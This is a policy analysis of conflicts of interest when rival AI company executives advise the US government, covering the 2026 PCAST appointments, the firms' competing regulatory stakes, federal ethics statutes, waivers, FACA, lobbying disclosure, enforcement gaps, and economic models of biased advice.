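# Conflicts of interest when rival AI executives advise governments on AI policy

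## What the conflict of interest is, and what would count as distortion

On March 25, 2026, President Donald Trump named the first thirteen members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of people from outside government. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) lists Jensen Huang, Mark Zuckerberg and Sergey Brin among them. Huang runs the chipmaker Nvidia, Zuckerberg runs Meta and Brin co-founded Google. So people with fortunes in artificial intelligence (AI), some of them direct competitors, now advise the government that decides how to regulate it.

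A person has a conflict of interest when a private stake could influence how they carry out a public duty, whether or not it does. The stake may be shares, a salary, a contract or the prospect of a job. A council member who owns chip stock and advises on chip exports has a conflict even if the advice is excellent.

A conflict of interest can exist without distorting policy. A policy is distorted if it differs from what the government would have chosen, with the same information, had the adviser had no private stake. Because this comparison holds information fixed, an executive who changes a minister's mind by explaining how a safety test works has changed policy without distorting it. Advice that the adviser would have given without the stake doesn't distort policy either, even if the advice is bad.

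Advisers can have a formal role, through an appointment as an official or a member of an official advisory body, or an informal one, in which they regularly influence officials without an appointment. The boundary between an informal role and lobbying is blurry. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has no seat on PCAST. He visited the White House in June 2026, in the same week that OpenAI published its proposal for federal AI rules (Farrell, 2026, *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*). One week of such activity is lobbying, but an executive who regularly influences a president over many months has an informal role. Ethics rules written for appointees, including the lighter US rules for temporary officials, generally do not cover that role.

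Two remedies often proposed are recusal, which means keeping a private stake but staying out of decisions that affect it, and divestment, which means selling the stake so that one can take part. Neither deals with the hope of a well-paid job afterwards, which is a large part of the worry about the revolving door, the movement of people between government posts and the industries those posts affect.

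Regulatory capture, the broadest of these terms, means that regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or one firm in it, instead of the public. The Harvard scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define it more strictly than most. Their definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, requires the tilt to be consistent or repeated and to come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A single favourable decision could therefore be distortion without being capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a much looser definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which would cover any process by which special interests affect state intervention, including ordinary lobbying. The article also gives reasons to expect trouble in AI especially: the technology changes fast, the companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold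 most of the resources.

### Why rivalry matters

An adviser can favour the whole industry, including rival companies, for instance by arguing for less regulation or more public spending on computing. An adviser can also favour one firm over its rivals, through a contract, an export licence or a rule that costs competitors more.

Including competitors on the same advisory body might restrain favours to a single firm, since the others have reason to object. It does much less to restrain favours to the whole industry, because no member loses from them, and it does little to protect companies without a seat. Goldman (2026), in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*, noted that PCAST left out Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and every Microsoft executive. The list has nobody from Anthropic either.

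The details of a rule can matter more to a company than whether the rule exists. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were drafting a bill in 2026 for models with the most advanced capabilities, and that Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies that have them. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a House draft would require audits twice a year of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. xAI is on only the second list, and Meta is on neither. Journalists compiled these lists, and the final wording could easily change them. Still, an executive from Meta or xAI who advised on the threshold would have an obvious stake in where it was set.

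Four policies divide the companies most clearly:

- **Model testing:** government or outside evaluators examine a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) for dangerous abilities.
- **Chip export controls:** a government limits who abroad can buy advanced AI chips.
- **Open-weight rules:** these govern models whose internal parameters anyone can download and run.
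- **Federal override:** a national law displaces US state laws on AI. Lawyers call this preemption.

The stakes below are inferences from how each company earns its money. The positions that the companies take in public can differ.

| | Model testing | Chip export controls | Open-weight rules | Federal override of state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nvidia** | Little direct cost; loses if tests slow its customers' spending | Loses sales abroad, above all in China | Loses from limits, since people who run their own models need chips | Small gain if customers expand faster |
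| **Meta** | Cost and delay; gains if the rule catches only rivals | Gains if Chinese rivals fall behind | Loses from limits on a kind of release it has used widely | Gains one rulebook in place of many |
| **xAI** | Cost and delay; gains if tests hold back larger rivals | Gains if Chinese rivals fall behind; loses if controls block data centres abroad | Small stake either way | Gains one rulebook |
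| **OpenAI** | Cost and delay; gains customers' trust and a hurdle for newcomers | Same as xAI | Gains from limits on free competitors, though it has released open models too | Gains one rulebook |
| **Anthropic** | Cost and delay; gains if rivals must match safety spending it already bears | Gains if Chinese rivals fall behind; loses some customers | Gains from limits, since it sells access to closed models | Gains one rulebook; loses if weak federal rules free its rivals |
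| **Google** | Cost and delay, which it can absorb more easily than small firms | Gains as a model developer; loses some cloud business abroad | Mixed: it sells closed models and gives away open ones | Gains one rulebook |
| **Large AI investors** | Lose if delay lowers the value of their holdings; start-ups feel fixed costs most | Depends on whether they hold chipmakers or model developers | Lose from limits if their start-ups build on free models | Gain, since small companies struggle with many rulebooks |

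Companies that ask for regulation have commercial interests in it too. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls for a national framework and a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian testing centre in the Commerce Department. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* points out that the proposal would also override state laws that address the same frontier risks. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* justifies the national approach on the grounds that testing requires expertise and access that no state can fully replicate. That may well be right, but one regulator also costs less to satisfy than many, and Farrell reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had already built a close relationship with CAISI. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found the proposal reasonable for a different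 reason. He thinks mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency is how to keep tests from becoming a licensing regime.

OpenAI's conduct elsewhere is hard to explain by a single motive. Its president helps fund a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that wants federal law to override state rules, while the company has asked California to toughen a state law it once opposed. In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, Stan (2026) suggests that OpenAI consistently wants to help write the rules, whichever government issues them.

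Anthropic set out some of its interests in the filing for its stock-market listing in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, inferred from it that the company expects to lose to rivals unless it can use AI to speed up AI development, and that it wants most of any slowdown to apply across the industry. A rule that slows everyone would protect a cautious company's competitive position. But the filing also lists ways in which regulation could hurt. Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, noted the risk that tighter Western rules might let competitors in less regulated countries move faster. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, highlighted a warning that the company's views on safety could themselves provoke political retaliation. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such a document, so this is weak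 evidence about how large the harms are, but it does count against the idea that supporting regulation is simply good business for Anthropic.

Commentators disagree about how often technology companies seek rules that shut out competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that they have rarely done so in recent decades, and that large firms have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who co-chairs PCAST, is more suspicious, and in September 2026 he described the alarm over AI as a political ploy by major players (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026). The watchdog group Revolving Door Project, in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), accuses Sacks himself of steering policy to the industry's benefit, pointing to his extensive AI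 and cryptocurrency investments. Both accusations infer a motive from a stake in the outcome, and that inference is hard to check.

### Three views of what to do

Some critics would bar people with a large stake in a policy from advising on it. I think an ordinary regulator would find their argument about visibility the strongest.

Such a regulator usually has to give notice of a new rule and invite comment. Engstrom (2013) argues in *Corralling Capture* that these procedures make rulemaking harder to capture than the smaller decisions agencies make out of public view, such as whether to enforce a rule against a particular company. Private advice to a president is even less visible. If nobody can observe the advice, a ban may be the only enforceable rule.

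Others would manage the conflict through disclosure and recusal. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that a prominent article on AI policy did not disclose the business affiliations of five of its seventeen authors, among them a Meta vice president, and argued that a policymaker who knew this might have read the article very differently. But disclosure only gives officials a reason to discount the advice, without showing them by how much. Recusal works well for a single contract but badly for someone whose company has a stake in nearly everything an AI council discusses, because full recusal would leave that person with little to do.

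Defenders consider the conflict acceptable because the expertise is scarce. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and officials who have never trained one may write useless or harmful rules. In its *Fact Sheet* (2025) on PCAST, the White House promised evidence-based recommendations from leading people in industry, academia and government. But Taylor (2026) observed in *White House Announces PCAST Members* that the eventual roster includes almost no university scientists, which makes the defenders' case harder to accept in full. Carpenter, however, warned in ProMarket that universities increasingly depend on corporate and government money, which can make their scholars less independent too. Engstrom would add that removing one channel of influence helps only if the alternative is better, and he doubts that congressional committees are any less open to pressure than agencies.

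### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to every adviser and company in the cases:

1. Did the adviser have a stake?
2. Did the adviser take part?
3. Did policy move the way the stake pointed?
4. Would it have moved anyway?

Financial disclosures and company filings can often establish an executive's stake. Showing that the executive took part in advising requires separate evidence, because a title proves little. PCAST had scheduled its first meeting for November 6, 2026, according to AIP's *The Week of Nov 2, 2026* (2026), but the administration cancelled it (Sunil, 2026, *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs*), so the council had yet to meet as a body more than seven months after the appointments. Companies also have other ways to influence policy. Meta put $65 million into the 2026 midterm elections and later took $25 million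 back, according to Anastasakos (2026, *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*). If a later policy favours Meta, the money may explain it better than Zuckerberg's seat on the council does.

The direction of policy is hard to use as evidence of distortion because many stakes in the table could favour opposite policies. A determined critic can therefore find a selfish motive behind almost any outcome. If Congress requires testing, the critic can say the large developers wanted a barrier against newcomers, and if it doesn't, that they wanted freedom from regulation. The only way to avoid this is to decide which policy a stake favours before looking at the result, and to count the developers' defeats as well as their wins. Engstrom notes that concentrated interests often lose, sometimes spectacularly.

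The hardest question is whether policy would have changed anyway, and researchers who study capture have struggled with it for decades. Many studies have found that government decisions match what an industry wanted. Carpenter and Moss (2013) point out in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that few have shown capture was the reason, because the public interest and the industry's interest sometimes coincide. Showing this requires some idea of what policy a government would have chosen without the influence, and Engstrom observes that people can defend virtually any policy as serving the public. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket using the intent of the statute as the benchmark. That helps less when the statute is still a draft, as with the House and Senate proposals of 2026.

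Sincere belief makes this even harder. Suppose an investor concluded ten years ago that AI would do enormous good and that regulation would mostly delay it. The investor bought shares in AI companies for that reason, and now gives a president the same opinion. The belief led to both the investment and the advice, so selling the shares might not change the advice. But years of profit and friendly company could also have made the belief more comfortable to hold, and the investor may be unable to tell whether they did. An executive at a safety-focused company who favours strict tests that the company expects to pass is in the same position. Some scholars call it "cultural capture" when officials come to think as an industry does, but Engstrom doubts that anyone can reliably distinguish this from officials being persuaded on the merits.

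Presidents also tend to pick advisers who already agree with them, so the policy may predate the adviser. Distortion is less likely if the government had announced the policy before the adviser arrived, or if experts with no stake recommended the same thing. It is more likely if officials favoured a different policy until the adviser intervened, or if the policy contains a narrow exemption that helps the adviser's company and that the adviser's stated principles do not explain. The most useful decisions to examine are those where the adviser's financial interests conflict with their stated beliefs, but there are few of these because people tend to invest in what they believe in.

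## US ethics rules for outside advisers

In the United States, an executive's legal status largely determines whether they may advise on a policy that affects their own company, and how much the public learns about their stake. An executive with a temporary government appointment can commit a crime by giving advice that they could lawfully give the president in an informal conversation if they had no appointment.

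The rules come from the criminal conflict-of-interest statutes, personnel law and the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which governs advisory groups. *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees* (1989) starts from the hypothesis that Congress drafted none of these laws specifically to set conflict-of-interest standards for advisers, which would explain why the laws fit together awkwardly.

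### Special government employees

Most outsiders who take a temporary post become special government employees (SGEs). Under 18 U.S.C. § 202, an SGE is someone the government appoints to perform temporary duties, full-time or occasionally, for no more than 130 days in any 365 consecutive days, with or without pay. A scientist who advises an agency on two afternoons a year can be an SGE, and Elon Musk was one during his months in government.

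The 130-day limit for special government employees (SGEs) applies to the number of days they are expected to work. When an agency appoints someone, it estimates in good faith how many of the next 365 days the person will work. If the work unexpectedly runs over, the person can keep SGE status until that period ends, according to guidance from the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which writes ethics rules for the executive branch. The agency must then make a new, realistic estimate. So working a 131st day is not an offence in itself, but an agency that expects someone to work more than 130 days cannot honestly call them an SGE.

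Agencies have disagreed about how to count an adviser's days of service. In a 2007 memo, the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) cited a presidential memorandum from the 1960s under which part of a day counts as a full day. OGE opposed a different method that the Defense Department had argued for. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, also concluded in 2007 that part of a day counts as a full day. However, OGE does not count unpaid days on which the adviser does only something trivial, such as answering a short email.

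Outsiders can rarely check how many days an adviser has worked. In September 2025 eight Democratic and independent members of Congress wrote to David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, to ask for his total. They calculated that he would have reached the 130-day limit on July 25 if he had worked every business day since the inauguration (Senator Warren's office, 2025). His investment firm said that he split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. Whether he did depends on which days in Silicon Valley included government work, and the White House had not made his total public.

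### What section 208 forbids

The main restriction, section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime for executive branch employees, including special government employees (SGEs), to participate personally and substantially in a particular matter that they know will affect their own financial interests or those of certain people and organisations close to them. The ban does not apply to the president or vice president.

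Giving advice counts as participation, so an adviser who never signs anything can still break the law. "Personally" includes directly supervising a subordinate who does the work. "Substantially" refers to how much the involvement matters, not necessarily how many hours it takes. An adviser who approves one critical step has probably participated substantially. Attending a dozen meetings on a rule only to take notes may not qualify.

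The hardest element of section 208 to apply to AI policy is the "particular matter". Under OGE's rules (5 CFR part 2640, 2009), section 208 covers matters that involve specific parties, such as a contract, a licence or a lawsuit, and matters of general applicability, such as a regulation for one industry. It doesn't cover broad policy directed at a large and diverse group of people.

A national plan for AI in schools, hospitals and factories is therefore probably too broad to count as a particular matter. A testing rule for the few companies that train frontier models is narrow enough. Export controls on AI chips affect buyers in many industries, but an ethics lawyer would probably treat them as a particular matter too because they focus on a small group of manufacturers. The ban is least likely to apply to a national strategy, even though such a strategy could be worth more to an AI company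 than any single contract.

The matter must also have a direct and predictable effect on the financial interest. An effect is direct if there is a close causal link between the government's action and the gain or loss, even if the gain or loss comes years later. It is predictable if there is a real possibility that it will occur, even if the amount is unknown. A testing rule that delays a model's release by months easily meets this standard for the developer, but it might not for an investor in a restaurant chain that uses the developer's chatbot. Effects that arise only because a policy changes the whole economy are not direct.

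Finally, section 208 treats the interests of certain other people and organisations as the adviser's own. These include the adviser's spouse, minor children and general partners; any organisation where the adviser is an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee; and anyone with whom the adviser is negotiating a job. A chief executive who owned no shares would therefore still have a disqualifying interest in decisions that affect the company. The rule on general partners matters for venture capitalists, whose partners may hold stakes in dozens of start-ups. The rule on job negotiations covers part of the revolving door between government and industry, but it applies only once talks have begun, not when an official merely hopes for an offer.

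### Exemptions for small holdings and committee members

Agencies once wrote their own general exemptions from section 208. Congress transferred that power to OGE in 1989, and OGE explained its uniform exemptions in the Federal Register (1996).

Several exemptions cover small investments. Under thresholds OGE set in 2002, employees may work on a matter involving specific parties if they hold no more than $15,000 of publicly traded securities in those parties. For a matter of general applicability, the limits are $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 in all of them combined. Even a small stake in a private company does not qualify, which matters in AI because investors have put so much money into private start-ups.

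Diversified mutual funds are exempt without limit. Funds that concentrate on one industry are treated less generously. *5 C.F.R. Subpart B—Exemptions Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* gives the example of an Energy Department employee with $75,000 in a fund of utility stocks. The employee cannot use the exemption for diversified funds to work on matters affecting a utility in the fund, but can apply for an individual waiver. A large holding in an AI fund would raise the same problem.

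The Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014) also lets an official who owns publicly traded stock in a company help decide whether to hire one of its employees. For example, an official with Nvidia shares could help recruit an Nvidia engineer.

A separate exemption lets SGEs on FACA advisory committees work on matters of general applicability even though their outside employer has a stake. According to the Department of Health and Human Services, the interest must come from an actual employment relationship, the matter must have no "special or distinct effect" on the member or employer except as part of a class, and the exemption does not cover stock in the employer.

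For AI executives, most cases depend on the difference between salary and stock. Suppose a committee includes two people from the same developer, an engineer who receives only a salary and a founder with a large shareholding. The engineer can advise on a rule that affects all developers alike, but the founder would need a waiver or another exemption that covers the shares. Since technology companies usually pay their senior people partly in stock, the exemption is least useful to the executives governments invite most often.

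### The two kinds of waiver

An ethics waiver gives one person written permission to take part despite a disqualifying interest. Section 208 provides two kinds, with different tests.

Any employee can receive a waiver under section 208(b)(1). The employee must first disclose the interest in full. The official responsible for the appointment must then determine, in writing and in advance, that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of the employee's work. Relevant factors include the value of the holding, its share of the employee's total wealth and how much discretion the employee would have. The Code of Federal Regulations' *5 C.F.R. Subpart C—Individual Waivers* adds the sensitivity of the matter, the government's need for the employee and whether a change of duties would reduce the problem.

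Comparing the holding with the adviser's total wealth favours rich advisers. Shares worth $5 million would be nearly everything some people own, but a minor asset for a billionaire. The comparison has some logic, because a billionaire may care less about a 10 percent gain on those shares. But that gain would be $500,000, which is still a lot of money, and the billionaire might also care about the company for non-financial reasons.

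Only SGEs who are members of a FACA committee, or candidates for one, can receive a waiver under section 208(b)(3). After reviewing the person's financial disclosure report, the appointing official must certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict of interest. The official can consider how hard it would be to find someone equally qualified without the conflicting interest.

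This test is easier to pass. An official could conclude that a $100 million holding is very likely to affect an adviser's judgment and still grant the waiver because few people understand how to train frontier models. Lawmakers thus wrote the defenders' argument about scarce expertise into the statute. The weakness is that the official who wants the adviser also decides how much the government needs them.

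The Office of Government Ethics (OGE) cannot block either waiver, though an executive order tells agencies to consult it when practicable and to send it a copy. Within the White House, the president's own counsel usually signs waivers, as happened with those for Sacks. The public can request copies, but an agency may withhold some financial details. A waiver lifts only the section 208 restriction, and only for the interests and matters it describes. It is evidence that the adviser had a stake and expected to take part, but it gives little indication of whether the stake influenced the advice.

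### Outside work and life after government

Ordinary federal employees generally cannot represent private clients before the government. Section 203 of Title 18 bans accepting pay for such representation, and *18 U.S.C. Section 205* (2025) bans acting as someone's agent or attorney, paid or unpaid. Both bans are much narrower for special government employees (SGEs). They cover only particular matters that involve specific parties, and only if the SGE worked on the matter personally and substantially for the government or the matter is pending in the department where the SGE serves. A pending matter alone does not trigger the bans if the SGE has served in that department for no more than 60 of the previous 365 days.

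A chief executive who has spent 20 days advising the Commerce Department could lobby it for a weaker testing rule. The executive could also argue there for a company contract if they had no part in it as a special government employee (SGE). A full-time engineer at the department could not do either.

SGEs are also exempt from section 209, which bars regular employees from taking outside pay for their government work. Warren and her colleagues pointed out that Sacks could draw income from his firm while serving only because he was an SGE, which is why the number of days he worked mattered to them.

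Section 207 applies after someone leaves government. Former employees may never contact the government on someone else's behalf to influence a matter involving specific parties if they worked on it personally and substantially. For two years, they also may not do so for any such matter that was pending under their responsibility in their last year. Senior officials must also wait a year before lobbying their old department on anything, but this rule exempts special government employees who served fewer than 60 days in their final year. None of these bans stops a former adviser from taking a job at an AI company. Most of these bans also allow the former adviser to help the company behind the scenes, as long as someone else contacts the government.

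### What the public can see

SGEs usually have to report their finances, but the public often cannot read the reports. The SGEs who file public reports are mainly those who work more than 60 days in a calendar year in positions above a certain pay level. Others generally file a confidential form, which ethics officials use to spot conflicts. An unpaid adviser may therefore file confidentially even after serving for a long time.

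Public reports are also imprecise. They give asset values in ranges, and the top range for a filer's own holdings is "over $50 million", so a $100 million stake and a $100 billion stake look the same. The confidential form does not require values for most assets. For an executive of a listed company, securities filings are likely to be more informative than either report, but holdings in private companies are harder to trace.

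### Representatives and informal advisers

The government invites some advisory committee members as representatives, to speak for a company, a union, an industry or another group with an interest in the subject. They are not government employees, sections 203 to 209 do not apply to them, and they generally file no financial disclosure. The reasoning is that everyone knows whose interests a representative is there to defend, so representatives have no duty of impartial judgment that a private stake could corrupt.

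Exempting representatives from the disclosure rules works if their role is clear. No one is misled when a committee lists a chip company's vice president as the semiconductor industry's representative. The exemption is less convincing when the government chooses the same person for technical expertise and uses the label to avoid the rules. Under Office of Government Ethics (OGE) guidance, members who give their own independent judgment are special government employees (SGEs), whatever their employer, so knowing an industry well does not by itself make an expert a representative.

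The conflict statutes normally do not cover informal advisers, but whether someone counts as one depends on the work they do as well as on what the government calls them. In 1977 the Office of Legal Counsel considered the case of an informal adviser to President Jimmy Carter. It concluded that private conversations with the president did not make the adviser an employee, but that the adviser needed an appointment as an SGE because he or she had also begun to coordinate the administration's work on one issue, calling and leading meetings of officials. By the same reasoning, Sam Altman could regularly give a president his views on a testing rule without becoming an employee. If he began chairing the meetings at which agencies drafted the rule, he would probably need an appointment, and section 208 would then apply.

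### When a meeting becomes an advisory committee

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 regulates most committees that include outsiders and that the president or an agency establishes or uses to get advice. Each committee needs a charter and a federal official to oversee it. Its members must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view they represent, and the government must keep special interests from improperly influencing its advice. The government normally has to announce meetings in advance, open them to the public, keep minutes and make the committee's papers available. Officials can close a meeting for certain reasons, such as protecting classified information or trade secrets.

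The most relevant requirement for rival AI companies is balance, but it is vague. Congress set no quota for academics, consumer groups or small firms. Judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce the requirement. Rival developers might balance one another on open-weight models, for instance, but not on whether developers need regulation at all.

A single executive who advises the president is not a committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), and a group of chief executives may not be one either. In *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. Clinton* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington explained that FACA covers people who advise as a group, not as individuals. The court looked for an organised structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose. FACA almost certainly does not apply if a president invites the heads of Nvidia, Google and Anthropic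 to dinner and asks each for an opinion. It probably does apply if the same people meet every month to agree on recommendations about export controls.

Officials who know the rule can usually avoid triggering it by asking for individual views, rotating the guests or never requesting a consensus. They can also have a subcommittee do the work in private, since subcommittees that report to a full committee generally do not have to open their meetings. In 2005, in a case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, the same court held that a group formally made up of officials stays outside FACA unless outsiders have a vote or veto over its decisions. Executives can therefore attend and argue without turning an official task force into an advisory committee.

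### What lobbying disclosure catches

The Lobbying Disclosure Act covers some of what FACA misses. A company that employs a lobbyist and spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, the threshold from 2025, must register and file quarterly reports. The reports list the issues, the lobbyists, the government bodies they contacted and the approximate cost, but not each meeting or what anyone said.

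Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, an employee counts as a lobbyist only after making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least 20 percent of their working time for the company on lobbying over three months. Few chief executives meet that test, and one who called the president every week could fall well short of it and never be named in the company's quarterly reports. The act also excludes communications made while participating in a committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, and written answers to an official's request for specific information. Each exclusion is reasonable on its own, but they make the reports a weak guide to an executive's personal influence.

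### One executive, three kinds of advice

A hypothetical executive at a company that trains frontier models draws a salary and owns $100 million of the company's publicly traded stock. She serves as a special government employee (SGE) on a Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) committee for 20 days a year and has no waiver. The government wants her views on a broad national AI strategy, a rule that would require frontier developers to submit their models for testing, and a contract for which her company is bidding.

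| | As an SGE | As a representative | As an informal adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Broad AI strategy** | May advise, because the strategy is too broad to be a particular matter | May advise on behalf of her company or industry | May advise |
| **Testing rule for frontier developers** | May not advise, because of her stock | May argue openly for her company's position | May advise; her company may have to report lobbying |
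| **Her company's contract bid** | May not advise | Section 208 does not apply, but procurement rules do | May promote the bid, within procurement rules |

The strategy is the easy case only while it stays broad. If the committee starts drafting a chapter on which models the government should test, that chapter may itself be a particular matter, and the adviser would then have to recuse herself from it.

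On the testing rule, the exemption for committee members covers her salary but not her shares. Selling all the shares could solve that, but it would be expensive. Regular employees who sell assets to comply with ethics rules can often defer capital gains tax, but Congress excluded special government employees (SGEs) from that benefit. A founder who had paid almost nothing for her stock could owe more than $20 million in federal tax if she sold it to serve as an unpaid adviser for 20 days.

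Even after the sale, she would have to show that the rule had no special effect on her employer, which may be difficult when a rule covers only four or five companies. A threshold that covers her company's next model but not a rival's would probably count as a special effect, though a requirement that costs every developer about the same probably would not. Alternatively, she could seek a waiver. Under section 208(b)(1), an official would have to find that a $100 million interest was unlikely to affect her integrity, which would be hard to justify unless her total wealth were much greater. Section 208(b)(3) would require only a finding that the government's need for her services outweighed the risk of a conflict.

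Her company's bid involves specific parties, so the exemption for committee members would not cover her even if she had sold the stock. An official could in theory waive the conflict, but it would be hard to explain why the government needed a bidder's help to choose the winner. Procurement law also forbids representatives and informal advisers to obtain rivals' confidential bids or the government's private evaluations, and bribery law applies to everyone. Someone who helped the government evaluate bids would no longer be acting as a representative, even if her appointment letter called her one.

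In this example, the executive has $100 million at stake whether or not she is an SGE, but recommending the testing threshold would be a crime only if she were one. Supporters of the system would argue that stricter rules make sense for SGEs because they speak with the government's authority and may see confidential information. That is a good reason to treat the roles differently, but the stricter rules also give an executive who wants influence a reason to avoid an appointment.

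### Who enforces the rules

The Office of Government Ethics writes the rules, trains ethics officials and reviews the financial reports of senior appointees. Ethics officials in each agency give day-to-day advice. Agency inspectors general investigate possible violations, and the Justice Department decides whether to go to court. A violation of section 208 carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if it was wilful, and the department can seek civil penalties instead. Private citizens cannot sue under section 208, so a rival company that suspects an adviser of bias can only complain. The White House Office, where many of the most influential advisers work, has no inspector general of its own.

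Several of these bodies have lost leaders or staff since 2025. In November 2024, the Senate confirmed David Huitema as OGE director for a five-year term by 50 votes to 46 (Davidson, 2024, *Senate confirms new government ethics chief*). Trump dismissed him on February 10, 2025. The statute sets the length of the term but does not expressly protect the director from dismissal. Doug Collins, the secretary of veterans affairs, and later Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, then filled the post temporarily while holding their full-time cabinet jobs.

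In June 2026 Trump chose Michael Chamberlain as the permanent director. *Trump picks conservative watchdog to head ethics office* (Bogardus, 2026) reports that Chamberlain founded the watchdog group Protect the Public's Trust and often raised ethics concerns about President Joe Biden's appointees. He has experience of scrutinising officials, but it is harder to predict whether he would scrutinise those of the president who nominated him. *119th Congress*, a list of nominations from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, shows a hearing on November 19 as the latest step, with no committee vote by early December.

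The losses extend beyond OGE. CREW, a watchdog group and frequent critic of Trump, counted 40 oversight posts that require Senate confirmation, most of them inspectors general. CREW's *Trump's gutting of oversight bodies makes Congress's role more critical* (November 2026) found that Trump had fired 19 of the 40 officials and that 22 posts were vacant. It also cited figures from the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, showing that inspectors general in cabinet departments issued 25 percent fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal year 2026 than their average for 2020 to 2024. The number of reports is a crude measure because some investigations matter much more than others, but staffing also fell by an average of 12 percent from 2024.

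Campaign Legal Center's *The Documented Decline of Ethics and Accountability in Federal Agencies* reached a similar conclusion about agencies' ethics offices, using the offices' own compliance data. Both groups favour stricter ethics enforcement, so their alarm is unsurprising. Neither finding shows that any AI adviser broke the law, but weaker enforcement makes the absence of a prosecution less reassuring and leaves more of the responsibility for compliance to the advisers' own lawyers.

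### Proposals to change the rules

Democrats introduced several bills on special government employees (SGEs) in 2025, mostly in response to Elon Musk's time as one. Representative Mark Pocan's ELON MUSK Act would bar SGEs from holding federal contracts. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury proposed the Special Government Employees Conflict of Interest Act, which would hold SGEs to rules closer to those for regular employees. Both bills went to committees in the Republican-controlled Congress and will lapse if they have not passed when it ends in early January 2027.

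The most serious objection to stricter rules is that they could drive away the experts whom the special government employee (SGE) category exists to attract. In a 2007 memo, the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) noted that one main purpose of the 1962 overhaul of the conflict laws was to help the government obtain temporary expertise. Some feared that counting days strictly would strip many experts and committee members of their SGE status, and OGE shared many of those concerns. Pocan aimed his contract ban at Musk, but it would be harsh on a university scientist with a small federal contract. Lawmakers could avoid much of this by applying the rules only to large contracts or shareholdings, though the cutoffs would be somewhat arbitrary.

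Another proposal, which Democrats included in broader ethics bills in earlier Congresses, would let a president remove the OGE director only for cause. Opponents can cite *Seila Law* (2020), in which the Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. OGE has much less power over private companies than that bureau, but the Court's reasoning still makes such a law vulnerable to a legal challenge.

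Stricter rules for special government employees (SGEs) could also push executives towards informal roles, where the government and the public would know less about their interests. Congress could respond by requiring officials to disclose their meetings with executives whose companies a pending rule would affect. This requirement would cover advisers who hold no appointment, and a president could still hear from them. It would reveal little about phone calls and private messages, and presidents of either party would probably object that they need confidential advice.

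## When advice from competing interests informs a government

A council of competitors is appealing because if one executive distorts the truth, a rival who knows better can object, and officials learn something from the argument. Economists have studied this idea since the 1980s and found that it works under some conditions and fails badly under others. Whether the rivals want different things matters much more than how many there are.

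### What interested advisers know

One argument for listening to people with a stake is that they have information officials lack. A company training a model knows how much computing power the work requires, which dangerous abilities its testers have found and how long a proper test takes. It also knows which proposed rules its engineers could satisfy on paper without making anything safer. Little of this is public, and some of it goes out of date within months.

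In *A Model of Expertise* (1999), Krishna and Morgan note that decision-makers rarely have specialised knowledge and that the experts who advise them are rarely disinterested. In AI, the work that gives people this knowledge often also gives them a stake in the policy. An executive knows what it costs to test a frontier model because their company would pay for the test. Excluding everyone with a stake would therefore exclude most people with recent first-hand experience.

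This argument supports asking companies questions more than it supports giving their chief executives seats on councils. A government can get much of the same information by requiring reports, testing models itself or hiring engineers who have sold their shares. An engineer who ran the tests last month probably knows more about them than the chief executive. Chief executives know most about how their companies would respond to a rule, for instance by delaying a release or building a data centre abroad. Officials need that information too, but they can hardly ever check it.

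Expertise also covers only part of most advice. An executive may know that a test would delay a model by six weeks, but whether the public should accept that delay for a smaller chance of disaster is a question of values, on which the executive has no more authority than anyone else. It is easy to mix facts and value judgments in conversation, as in "the test isn't worth it", and an official without technical training may struggle to separate them.

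### What one biased adviser can credibly say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model of biased advice. An adviser knows a fact that the decision maker doesn't, and wants a somewhat different decision from the one the decision maker would make if they knew it. Economists call this "cheap talk" because the adviser can say anything without direct penalty and the decision maker cannot check it.

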